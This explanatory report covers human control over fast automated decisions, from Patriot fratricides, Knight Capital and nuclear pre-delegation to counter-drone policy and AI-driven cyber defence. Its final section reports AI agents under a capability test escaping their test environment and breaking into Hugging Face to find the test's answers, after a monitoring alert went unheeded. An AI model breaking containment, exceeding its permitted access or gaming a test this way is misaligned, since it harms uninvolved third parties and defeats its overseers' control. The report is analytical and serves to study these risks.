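Ten days later another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* that commanders had become more cautious after the first accident and kept the launchers on standby. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The officer had meant to prepare for a decision about whether to fire, but the order left no time to make one. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the two accidents to a combination of human and machine failures,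 including the organisation's habit of using the automatic settings.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a firm that handled more than a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had far longer to use its veto. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its programs began buying and selling shares by mistake. Staff took about 45 minutes to stop it, and the firm lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

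The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later found that a technician had missed one of eight servers when copying Knight's new code for its order system. That server still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

Power Peg split a customer's order into many small ones and was meant to stop once the full order was filled. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted how much had been filled, without checking whether Power Peg still worked. When the market opened at 9.30, the eighth server started sending small orders and didn't stop. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

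From 8.01, 89 minutes before trading began, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg and an error. Nobody had designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. Once the market opened, a monitoring screen showed shares piling up in an account with a limit of $2 million. The screen did not display the limit or sound an alarm, and it could lag when trading was heavy.

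Knight's staff could see that something was wrong, but not what was causing it. They had no procedure for such an event and tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This made matters worse, because those servers then started running Power Peg too.

If Knight had disconnected the whole system after five minutes and looked for the fault afterwards, it would have lost about $50 million, assuming the average rate of loss. This estimate is crude because the losses did not build up evenly, but it shows how expensive it was to diagnose the problem first. A rival, Getco, took Knight over the following year.

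A trading firm can stop trading first and investigate afterwards, because an hour's pause loses it some business and annoys its customers. The Patriot crew had no safe way to stop, since a real missile would have kept coming. A veto is most useful where stopping does little harm, and an organisation can often arrange that in advance, for example by keeping a second system ready to take over. It should also give whoever holds the veto information that does not depend on the machine, and let them practise using the veto.

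### Five seconds to think

In *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, Jacqueline Viteznik of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, argues that the law should require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. She imagines a naval officer whose screen shows an approaching boat, a confidence score of 94% and an authorisation to fire. The officer has time to read the score but not to ask what the other 6% might be.

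The five-second figure comes from studies of drivers who have to take back control from an automated car. With less than about three seconds, they can't form even a basic picture of what is happening around them. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which extra time adds less. For an upper limit, Viteznik uses research on identifying friendly forces in combat, where delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made identification much worse.

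The rule would apply by default to lethal decisions about people, vehicles, ships and aircraft when time is not critical. It would exempt systems that intercept incoming rockets, shells and missiles, some of which have only milliseconds to respond. Commanders could waive the rule when an operation required it, or impose a longer wait, for example where many civilians live nearby.

The main objection, which Viteznik raises herself, is that China or Russia might field weapons that don't wait. She answers that American systems already work with delays, because data often arrives late and communications fail. Waiting five seconds before bombing a parked truck does very little harm, and if the truck is about to fire, the commander can waive the rule.

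It is less clear that the rule would prevent mistakes. ARI uses the Tornado as an example and puts the time from detection to impact at under ten seconds, which is hard to reconcile with the British inquiry's finding that the crew had about a minute. If the inquiry was right, the crew already had twelve times the proposed five-second minimum. The software had also classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, so the rule would probably have exempted the engagement. An exemption based on the type of target fails when the software misidentifies the target. Viteznik claims only that a minimum would make it possible to correct such mistakes, not that five seconds would have saved the Tornado.

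Another weakness is that the clock measures how long the weapon waits, not how long the officer thinks. If ten recommendations appear at once and each waits five seconds, the officer has an average of half a second to consider each one. A better rule would also limit how many decisions one person can receive at a time. Driving is also only a rough guide to targeting, because a driver can see the road, while the officer may see only the machine's conclusion.

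Even so, a fixed minimum has an advantage over vaguer rules, because an engineer can build it into a weapon and an inspector can check it. It would at least rule out the instant authorisation in Viteznik's example.

### What American policy requires

Current American policy sets no minimum time for human decisions. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

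A commander may exercise this judgement without approving every shot, by choosing where and when to release a weapon, for how long and against what kind of target. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that the phrase has no formal definition, and that the United States said in 2016 it had kept the wording vague on purpose because the right amount of judgement depends on the circumstances. A weapon attacking ships in an empty sea may need less supervision than one in a city. But the vagueness makes the standard hard to fail. ARI complains that an operator who merely glances at a recommendation could satisfy it.

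The directive also requires displays that a trained operator can easily understand, that show what the system is doing and that provide clear ways to switch its functions on and off. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its operators intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions. Testing must include realistic conditions and an enemy who adapts. These rules address some of what went wrong with the Patriot, though they can't ensure that a crew has a second source of information.

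US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before use. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets by itself once switched on. The directive does not require this review for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected, or for supervised systems that defend bases and vehicles against sudden attacks.

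If the situation changes after a person orders an attack, it can be unclear whether the person or the weapon chose the targets. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks that a scout found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones search for them one by one, they may still be attacking the group a person selected, or they may be choosing targets for themselves.

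The directive also excludes cyber capabilities and systems that are not weapons, including some of the systems that put people under the most time pressure. Software such as Maven can therefore shape a commander's choice of targets without being an autonomous weapon, as long as a person approves the attack.

According to NDTV, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The new text says that humans are currently in the loop, but it also describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems, and warns that relying on AI raises serious moral and legal problems. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true, because the doctrine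 presents AI-initiated action as a future possibility rather than current practice.

In June 2026, President Trump gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year after that. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the update to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A system would meet that definition if a person could veto its actions, even without approving each one. The memorandum does not specify whether the Pentagon should keep the words "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the directive.

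The 90 days ran out by the end of September 2026, and there is no public sign of a revised directive. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the revision without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. For now, the 2023 version is the only public statement of the rule.

Congress could settle the question by law, but the section on autonomous weapons in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 is about who would run them. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that this section, 917, would allow a new Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, with its own budget, specialist careers and authority to test equipment. The Pentagon has begun planning a similar command, which it wants to set up by October 2027. Section 917 was only in the Senate's version of the bill,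 and by December 2026 Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* was describing support for such a command in the bill as tenuous.

Any rules will need people to apply them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not match the department's guidelines on responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to represent all the Pentagon's AI projects. But the office that helps train staff on the guidelines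 had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and the auditors thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

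## What is gained and risked by authorising actions in advance?

Some decisions have to be made within seconds, and sometimes the person entitled to make them is asleep, cut off or dead. An organisation can prepare for both situations by pre-delegation, which means deciding beforehand what a subordinate or a machine may do. Hospitals do this when they let nurses give adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction without calling a doctor. The patient gets the drug minutes sooner, but under a rule that a doctor wrote without seeing the patient.

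### The parts of a pre-delegation

In a hypothetical example, a company authorises its security software in advance to cut a laptop off from the network for up to four hours if the laptop encrypts more than 100 files in a minute. The software may not delete anything or take any action on a server. Any engineer on duty can reconnect the laptop sooner.

The rule sets out who may act (the software), what triggers the action (100 files in a minute), what the action is (cutting off one laptop), how long it lasts (four hours) and how somebody can revoke it (an engineer reconnects the laptop).

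The trigger is the hardest part to get right. An employee who encrypts a folder of holiday photos will set it off, and an attacker can avoid it by encrypting only 90 files a minute. The limit on the action matters most when the trigger fails, because it caps the damage. How much revocation helps depends on the action. An engineer can reconnect a laptop, but nobody can call back a ballistic missile, so withdrawing permission to launch one helps only before it is fired.

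Unlike an order to a machine, an order to a colonel can contain phrases like "major attack", because the colonel can work out what they mean on the day. He can also notice that the order's conditions have been met for a trivial reason, and telephone someone. But he may panic, pass his authority down to a captain, or refuse to act when the plan depends on him.

Software can act in milliseconds at any hour, but it needs a trigger it can measure, and it acts whenever that trigger is met. A badly chosen trigger produces the same mistake everywhere at once. If a routine update makes every laptop in the company encrypt its files, the rule above will cut off the whole company, including the engineers who are supposed to reconnect it.

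### When to act without asking

A simple test is to compare what acting would save if the alarm is real with what it would cost if the alarm is false. Acting without asking makes sense when:

*probability that the alarm is real × loss avoided > probability that it is false × cost of acting wrongly*

People tend to overestimate the first probability, because even a very accurate detector can produce alarms that are nearly always false. Suppose one in every 100,000 checks coincides with a real attack, and the detector catches 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the other checks. Over 100,000 checks, it will give about one true alarm and 100 false ones, so an alarm has about a 1% chance of being real.

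A 1% chance that an alarm is real is enough to justify isolating a laptop if doing so by mistake causes a loss of 1 and stopping a real attack avoids a loss of 500. The expected loss avoided is 0.01 × 500 = 5, while the expected loss from a mistake is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. The same chance does not justify an irreversible strike that would cause a loss of 500 if the alarm were false and avoid a loss of 500 if it were real. The expected loss avoided is still 5, but the expected loss from a mistake rises to 0.99 × 500 = 495.

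By the same inequality, the lowest probability that justifies acting is the harm from acting wrongly divided by the sum of that harm and the loss avoided by acting correctly.

| Action (invented values) | Cost of acting wrongly | Loss avoided | Alarm must be at least this likely to be real | Passes at 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop | 1 | 500 | 0.2% | Yes |
| Shut down the main server | 20 | 500 | 3.8% | No |
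| Launch an irreversible strike | 500 | 500 | 50% | No |

A second detector helps a great deal if its errors are unrelated to the first one's. If both have the same accuracy and both must detect an attack to raise an alarm, false alarms fall from 100 in every 100,000 checks to 0.1, because 0.1% of 0.1% is one in a million. The pair still catches 98% of real attacks, so an alarm from both is about 91% likely to be real. But two detectors that use the same satellite picture or run the same faulty software may make the same error, in which case the second doesn't help.

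Even the strike passes on paper at 91%, so the two values need a closer look. The "loss avoided" should be the loss that acting now prevents compared with acting after asking someone. A country whose forces can survive an attack and retaliate later avoids little loss by launching early, while a mistaken launch starts a nuclear war.

A country that fears losing its weapons in a first strike will see much more to lose by not acting. If it thinks that loss would be four times as bad as acting by mistake, it will act when it believes an attack is 20% likely, instead of 50%. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, expect such countries to be the most willing to automate. They cite research suggesting that Chinese officials worry more about missing a disarming attack, while American officials worry more about false alarms. They also note that nobody has data on what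 precedes a surprise nuclear attack, so a figure like "99% detection" would be a guess.

The harm from acting wrongly is also hard to estimate when the rival can see the action and respond. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026) suggests asking four questions before acting on a warning: whether others can see the response, whether it is reversible, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it narrows later options. Quietly waking a headquarters staff raises little concern on any of the four, while sending bombers towards a border raises concern on most of them, even if the bombers have orders to turn back.

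### Eisenhower's instructions

In the 1950s American planners feared that a Soviet attack would kill the president or cut him off before he could order a response. The 1956 policy, quoted in The President and the Bomb's *NSC 5602/1, Basic National Security Policy*, left the president to decide whether to authorise the use of nuclear weapons in advance. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* records that in April 1956 Dwight Eisenhower authorised their use for defence against air attack on the United States, under specified conditions, and that on 22 May 1957 he approved a new, wider authorisation.

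Turning that authorisation into instructions took more than two years, partly because Eisenhower kept tightening the wording. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes a meeting in June 1958 at which Eisenhower objected that giving the authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". He wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. In November 1959 he asked the deputy defence secretary, Thomas Gates, to meet the commanders and make sure they all understood the instructions the same way.

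The finished instructions named the kinds of attack that could justify a nuclear response, so that a border skirmish could not trigger one. These included a missile launched at the United States from a submarine and a major assault on an area abroad where large American forces were stationed. The assault didn't have to be nuclear, so, as Burr notes, the commander in Europe could have answered a conventional invasion of West Germany with nuclear weapons. His authority would last only until he could reach the president or a successor.

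A commander's authority to act alone depended on the target. The White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964), written for President Johnson, lists four situations, two of them defensive. The National Security Archive, a research group that obtained the documents, explains the limits and says Johnson's instructions were essentially the same as Eisenhower's.

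| Situation | Did the commander have to try to reach the president? | What he could attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US by air or through space | No | The attackers in the air |
| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | No | Military targets at sea |
| Soviet strategic attack on the US | Yes, by every effort that would not endanger his command | Soviet territory |
| Attack on US forces overseas | Yes, by the same effort | The attacking forces, but not Soviet territory unless the US was also under attack |

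This follows the decision rule. Eisenhower thought that using nuclear weapons on military targets far from civilians was "a very much less serious matter", so he allowed it on less evidence. The limit on attacking Soviet territory was meant to stop a fight over Berlin from automatically becoming a world war, but it would have worked only if the Soviets had held back too.

The condition for acting after losing contact with Washington was weaker. The Atlantic commander's orders, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian as *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, required him to try every available means of communication, including some he was supposed to identify in advance. If he established that communication was impossible, he could assume that an attack on the United States had occurred. The orders to the head of the bomber and missile force, in the Office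 of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, refer to an attack authenticated by procedures the president had approved, but censors removed the passage on what he could do next.

Silence is poor evidence of an attack if radios often fail. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific for the RAND Corporation, later wrote that the link between Hawaii and Washington failed for some part of every day, though no attack had occurred. Ellsberg also found that the Pacific commander, Admiral Harry Felt, had passed his authority to officers below him, whose links to Hawaii were no more reliable. Eisenhower had said in December 1958 that nobody should pass the authority down without his specific approval.

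As one safeguard, commanders had to warn bomber crews that they might be ordered to turn back before reaching their targets. This made a mistaken attack order partly reversible for a few hours. The long-range missiles that entered service from 1959 could not be recalled after launch.

No commander ever used the authority, but a few decades without disaster can't show that the risk was small. Secrecy also kept the public from judging that risk. When the Republican candidate Barry Goldwater talked about pre-delegation during the 1964 election campaign, Johnson denied that the authority existed, and he did not correct the record after an adviser suggested a statement. In 1998, the Los Angeles Times article *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* quoted unnamed sources who said some pre-delegation still existed.

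### The alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to tell his superiors whether an attack was under way. According to Horowitz and colleagues, a siren sounded, a red screen flashed "launch" and "missile strike", and the system showed its highest confidence level. Petrov had a "funny feeling" and thought the odds that the attack was real were about even, so he reported a malfunction.

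Petrov was right. The usual explanation is that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for the flames of rocket engines. He later said that he doubted anyone would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that the ground radars had not confirmed the attack. The alert would still have met the conditions for a machine authorised to act on the satellites' highest level of confidence.

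Unlike software with a single trigger, Petrov could use knowledge that nobody had put into the warning system. The story doesn't prove the common claim that he prevented a war, because he had no authority to launch anything, and the leaders above him might have waited for the radars or distrusted the warning themselves.

Even odds are also exactly at the 50% threshold for the strike in the table, so a nervous officer with the same evidence could have reported an attack. Horowitz and colleagues suggest changing the display. The satellites had measured a flash, and a screen that showed "flash" would have left the interpretation to Petrov, although interpreting it takes an officer a little longer.

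### Perimeter

Soviet leaders faced a harder version of Petrov's problem, because if they waited to find out whether a warning was real, the missiles might kill them before they could give an order. Soviet engineers designed a system called Perimeter, often known as the "dead hand", to make retaliation possible even if that happened.

Horowitz and colleagues piece together the system's design from interviews with former Soviet officers. Somebody had to activate the system in a crisis. Sensors then monitored Soviet soil for the light, radiation, ground tremors and pressure of a nuclear explosion. If they detected one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the General Staff, the military's central command. If no order to halt came within a set period, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, the system passed launch authority to duty officers in an underground bunker.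 The officers could then launch rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch codes to the missiles in their silos.

In this version, the machine determines who has the authority to launch, but a person still decides whether to do so. Accounts differ on how automated the system was. Some former officials said the Soviet Union had studied and perhaps developed a dead hand but never put it into service, though they may have meant a fully automatic version. Several others confirmed that the system was active but left unclear how automated it was.

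Perimeter required much stronger evidence than a satellite warning. The false alarm of 1983 would not have met its conditions, because no bomb had exploded. Activating the system only in a crisis also makes sense under the decision rule. If real attacks rise from one in 100,000 checks to one in 1,000, the chance that the same alarm is real rises from 1% to about 50%. But crises also bring more military activity, which causes more false alarms, so the gain may be smaller.

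The duty officers were a weaker safeguard than they may seem. By the time they received authority, they would have been told of nuclear explosions and heard nothing from their commanders, all through the system they were supposed to check. The Patriot crew in Kuwait was in a similar position.

Perimeter may, surprisingly, have given leaders more time to decide. Former officers told interviewers that its purpose was to calm their own leaders, who would feel less pressure to "use or lose" their missiles if they knew that retaliation would follow anyway. A leader who trusted the system could wait to see whether a warning was false. Keeping it secret from the Americans fits that purpose, but would make less sense if the aim was to frighten them. The later section on deterrence covers automated retaliation as a threat.

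*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) calls Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand", a precedent for automating launch decisions. The paper doubts that every nuclear power would keep people in control, despite recent assurances from several, and suggests that weaker states that are losing ground might be tempted to automate. The concern is reasonable, but if the fuller accounts of Perimeter are right, it is a precedent for automating the transfer of launch authority while leaving the last decision to a person.

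### Seconds to stop a rising missile

Missile defence can leave no time for that last decision. The boost phase is the first few minutes of a missile's flight, while its engines are burning. This is an attractive time to attack because the missile is bright and has not yet released its warheads or any decoys, but a solid-fuel intercontinental missile burns for only about three minutes.

The American Physical Society, an association of physicists, concluded in *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) that stopping ten North Korean Hwasong-18 missiles fired in quick succession would take about 16,000 interceptors in orbit. So many are needed because interceptors in low orbit keep moving, and at any moment only a few are close enough to reach a missile before its engines stop.

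The time budget from the first section shows how little time this leaves people to decide. Suppose the engines burn for 180 seconds, sensors need 45 seconds to detect the missile and work out its course, and the nearest interceptor is 500 km away and flies at 4 km a second. (These are round numbers that ignore the time the interceptor takes to accelerate.) The flight takes 125 seconds, which leaves 180 − 45 − 125 = 10 seconds to decide.

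A defence can give people more time to decide if it has more interceptors. An interceptor fired immediately after detection has 135 seconds to fly and can reach 540 km. If people take 30 seconds to decide, it has 105 seconds and can reach 420 km. The area an interceptor covers is proportional to the square of its range, so the defence then needs about 65% more interceptors for the same coverage.

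With ten seconds to act, a person can do little more than confirm what the screen shows. To be useful, people have to decide earlier when to switch the system on, which launch areas it covers, and which rockets it must leave alone. A satellite launcher can look much like a missile in its first minute, so the trigger might exclude launches that a country has announced, but this would give an attacker a reason to announce a missile launch as a satellite launch.

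Shooting down a satellite launcher by mistake would be expensive and could start a crisis, but a real missile that isn't stopped could destroy a city. If the harm avoided is 1,000 times the harm done by a mistake, the alarm needs to be only 0.1% likely to be real to justify an interception. The case for automatic action is therefore stronger for boost-phase defence than for retaliation, provided that other nuclear powers don't mistake a burst of interceptors for the start of an attack on them.

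### Permission for cyber operations

Pre-delegation can also save days or weeks by removing the need for a meeting. Under a 2012 directive from President Obama, American cyber operations with significant consequences needed the president's approval after several departments had discussed them. President Trump replaced the directive in August 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2020 that the memorandum allowed the president to delegate well-defined authorities to the defence secretary for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace.

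In November 2018, according to American press reports, US Cyber Command cut the internet connection of a Russian "troll farm" on the day of the midterm elections. An operation against election interference loses most of its value if approval comes after the vote. In 2022 the Biden administration reviewed the policy of delegating authority for such operations and reportedly kept most of that authority in place.

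Advance authorisation of this kind delegates the decision to a very senior subordinate, which doesn't help a defender who has 29 minutes before an intruder reaches a second machine. An offensive operation also depends on access to the target's network, which may take months to obtain, so a quick decision is possible only if somebody has already secured that access.

The meetings gave other agencies a chance to object. An intelligence agency may be listening on the server that the military wants to disable, and diplomats may know that the server is in a friendly country. Malicious code can also spread far beyond its target. NotPetya, which Russia released against Ukraine in 2017, damaged companies around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion in losses. Because NSPM-13 is classified, outsiders can't check its triggers, its limits on action or how long each delegation lasts.

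### Drones over American bases

Drones give base commanders very little time. A small drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 2 km in 100 seconds. If it takes 40 seconds to detect and identify and 10 seconds to jam, a commander has 50 seconds to decide, which is enough for someone on the base but not for a call to Washington. (These figures are invented.)

American commanders already had some authority to act. A law known as section 130i allows action against drones at facilities and assets on an approved list. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) notes that the military's standing rules also let commanders respond to a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, even at sites not on that list.

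In December 2025 the Pentagon gave base commanders more discretion to act against drones. According to *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland* (C-UAS means counter-drone), published by the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, commanders can act beyond the base fence and treat unauthorised surveillance as a threat. They judge by the "totality of circumstances", and the department deliberately avoided detailed criteria for when to engage. Each commander had 60 days to write procedures for their base. Smith (2026), in *DOW Task Force Issues Updated Counter-UAS Guidance for Homeland Installations*, reported the release of the guidance in January.

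This policy broadens its triggers, whereas Eisenhower spent years narrowing his. The difference is partly justified, because wrongly bringing down a hobbyist's drone does far less harm than wrongly using a nuclear weapon. But jamming can interfere with other radio equipment, and a drone that falls outside the fence may land on someone. A vague trigger is easiest to defend for the mildest actions, such as tracking a drone or finding its pilot.

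A memorandum that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 addresses a different delay, the months it can take to get permission to field counter-drone equipment. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials who review requests must treat delay as an operational risk. In terms of the decision rule, they must count the loss from waiting as well as the loss from approving a bad system.

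Executive Gov lists the main changes. The Pentagon aims to approve tested systems to connect to its networks in days or weeks instead of months. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Legal reviews of weapons should take no more than 10 days once the lawyers have the information they need. Officials should give temporary or conditional approval when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable. If an official has not acted on a request after 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's office.

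The memorandum does not expand who may shoot down drones. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a reprint of the Pentagon's press release, states that the policies and procedures for operational use remain unchanged, including those under section 130i. So the memorandum speeds up the supply of equipment, and the December policy governs what commanders may do with it.

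Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance on 5 November. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, found that the changes mostly concern which lawyers handle the reviews. Under the corrected version, officials are to record any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force.

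Labelling delay as a risk corrects a bias towards delay, since an official who approves a faulty jammer may be blamed for an accident, while people may never connect a successful drone attack to a delayed approval. It could also create a bias towards approval, because a refusal now needs a signed explanation, which makes approval the easier choice when the evidence is mixed. Commanders with broad discretion may then receive equipment on temporary approval before anyone has finished documenting how it behaves around other aircraft and radios.

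## Can automated defences keep up without doing harm of their own?

The last section's rule for cutting off a laptop is a small example of defensive automation. Companies automate much larger parts of their defence, and warships have carried guns that can fire by themselves since 1980. These systems can respond when people have no time to decide, but their mistakes take effect just as quickly. In 2024, one faulty update to a security program crashed about 8.5 million computers.

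### From alarm to repair

Defending a network against an intruder takes five steps: detecting the intrusion, investigating it, containing it, patching the flaw that let the intruder in, and restoring the damaged systems. Software can now do at least part of each step without human help, but some of its actions are much easier to undo than others.

| Step | What software can do without approval | What it takes to undo |
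|---|---|---|
| Detect | Sort millions of events and page an engineer | Nothing, because no system has changed |
| Investigate | Read logs and reconstruct the attack | Nothing, because no system has changed |
| Contain | Cancel passwords, end sessions, isolate machines | New passwords and reconnection, with work interrupted until then |
| Patch | Write, test and install a repair | The old version, if the machine still starts |
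| Restore | Wipe a machine and rebuild it from a clean copy | Impossible for any evidence or unsaved work on the old machine |

Companies can automate the first two steps with little risk, since a false alarm only distracts whoever reads it. Containment is the first step where automation interrupts people's work, and the one where speed matters most.

Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* explains why defenders need to contain an intrusion all at once. A criminal used AI agents to break into a company's network in less than 10 hours, a job that Unit 42 thinks would have taken a human team about two weeks. The agents left several ways back in. If a defender closes these one at a time, the intruder can use those still open to make more. Unit 42 therefore recommends automated playbooks that cancel passwords, end sessions, isolate cloud accounts and freeze the company's software release system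 simultaneously, steps that might take a person an hour.

Unit 42 belongs to a company that sells such automation, but its own account also reports that a slower kind of defence succeeded. The agents tried to plant hidden access in the files that set up the targeted company's cloud systems, but strict controls on changing those files, which work regardless of an attack's speed, blocked them.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

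Patching is harder to automate than containment, because the software has to understand a flaw well enough to remove it without breaking anything else. The largest test so far is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run from 2023 to 2025 by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and its counterpart for health. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied that final using the teams' code and the organisers' records.

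The organisers planted 63 flaws in copies of real open-source programs, such as the network analyser Wireshark. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, basing them on old ones, so that the AI models couldn't have seen them in training. Each team's system then ran for about 143 hours without human help, with $85,000 to spend on computing and $50,000 on language models.

A system could score by submitting an input that crashed the program, proving that a flaw existed, or a patch that removed the flaw. It could also score by judging whether a bug report was correct or by linking findings about the same flaw. A patch earned up to 6 points and a crashing input up to 2. Late submissions lost up to half their value, and inaccurate ones reduced the team's score.

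DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68% of those planted and about 80% of those found). They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't planted, and supplied 11 patches for such flaws. Teams took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch.

DARPA also gives an average cost of $152 per task, but that is not the cost of a patch. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines it as the cost of any success, including a correct verdict on a bug report. The teams spent about $359,000 in total and patched 43 planted flaws and 11 real ones, which works out to about $6,600 per patched flaw. A single system would probably cost less, because the seven teams were spending money to find and patch many of the same flaws.

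Reliability mattered more than ingenuity. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for the runner-up, Trail of Bits, mostly because its system kept running. Trail of Bits' system stopped submitting after the third of seven phases, and that of Theori, in third place, stopped after the fourth. Another system produced more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw, ran out of resources and crashed. Without its 16.3-point penalty for inaccurate submissions, Theori would have come second and won another $1.5 million.

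Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied only basic techniques would have finished in the top three. Many of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, so they have some reason to praise reliability. But the records of which systems stopped support them.

Two simple AI tools were each given proof of 63 software flaws and asked for patches. One produced valid patches for 31 flaws and the other for 33, at a total cost of $341 in model fees. Checking the patches by hand took two person-weeks, but was necessary because a patch can pass every automated test and still be wrong. For example, a patch that stops a crash by rejecting all large files will pass if the tests use only small ones.

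### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the finalists had gone on to find 83 more vulnerabilities across more than 30 software projects in real use. This is the kind of prevention Hutchins prefers to racing attackers, but they can still exploit a flaw until the people who run the software install the repair.

Security companies used AI to help find flaws in PHP, a programming language behind roughly 70% of the world's websites. After the companies disclosed the flaws on 21 October 2026, attempts to hack sites surged into the millions, according to The Straits Times' *Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks*. It isn't clear whether the attackers used AI, but they didn't need it to find the flaws because the companies had already disclosed them.

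Suppose a company can test and install 20 patches a month and receives 20. If AI triples the number of flaws found, each month 60 patches will arrive and the backlog will grow by 40. Although each patch is an improvement, the backlog makes the company easier to attack, because publishing a patch shows attackers which flaw it repairs. Automated installation would clear the backlog, but the company would be trusting patches that none of its staff had checked. Horizon3, a security company that already uses AI to find weaknesses and verify repairs, describes automatic repair at machine speed as the next frontier of its work.

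AI companies can give defenders a head start by letting them use a powerful model before everyone else. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* mentions two such programmes: OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, part of its Daybreak initiative, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Both restrict the companies' most capable models for cyber work to approved users.

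The benefit depends on how the members use the time. If attackers will get an equally good model in six months, and members take two months to find flaws and write patches, everyone else has four months to install the patches. If members take five months, everyone else has one, which is less than the 43-day median for repairing a flaw already under attack. Small organisations outside the programme also depend on members to look for flaws in the software these small organisations use. The AI company also has to decide who counts as a defender, preferably before those defenders face an emergency.

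### The Hugging Face intrusion from the defender's side

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, with their usual safeguards reduced. The models, running as agents, escaped from the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers.

OpenAI had the first chance to stop them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, 12 days before the attack began. On-call staff traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but decided that the test didn't need to stop. The tool had worked and staff had enough time to act, but they misjudged what they saw.

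The intrusion reached Hugging Face's production systems over the weekend of 11 July. The company's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July, says that language models sorted its security records and that a combination of signals revealed the break-in. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as saying this was difficult because its staff had to connect thousands of weak signals from several systems while the agent kept trying new paths.

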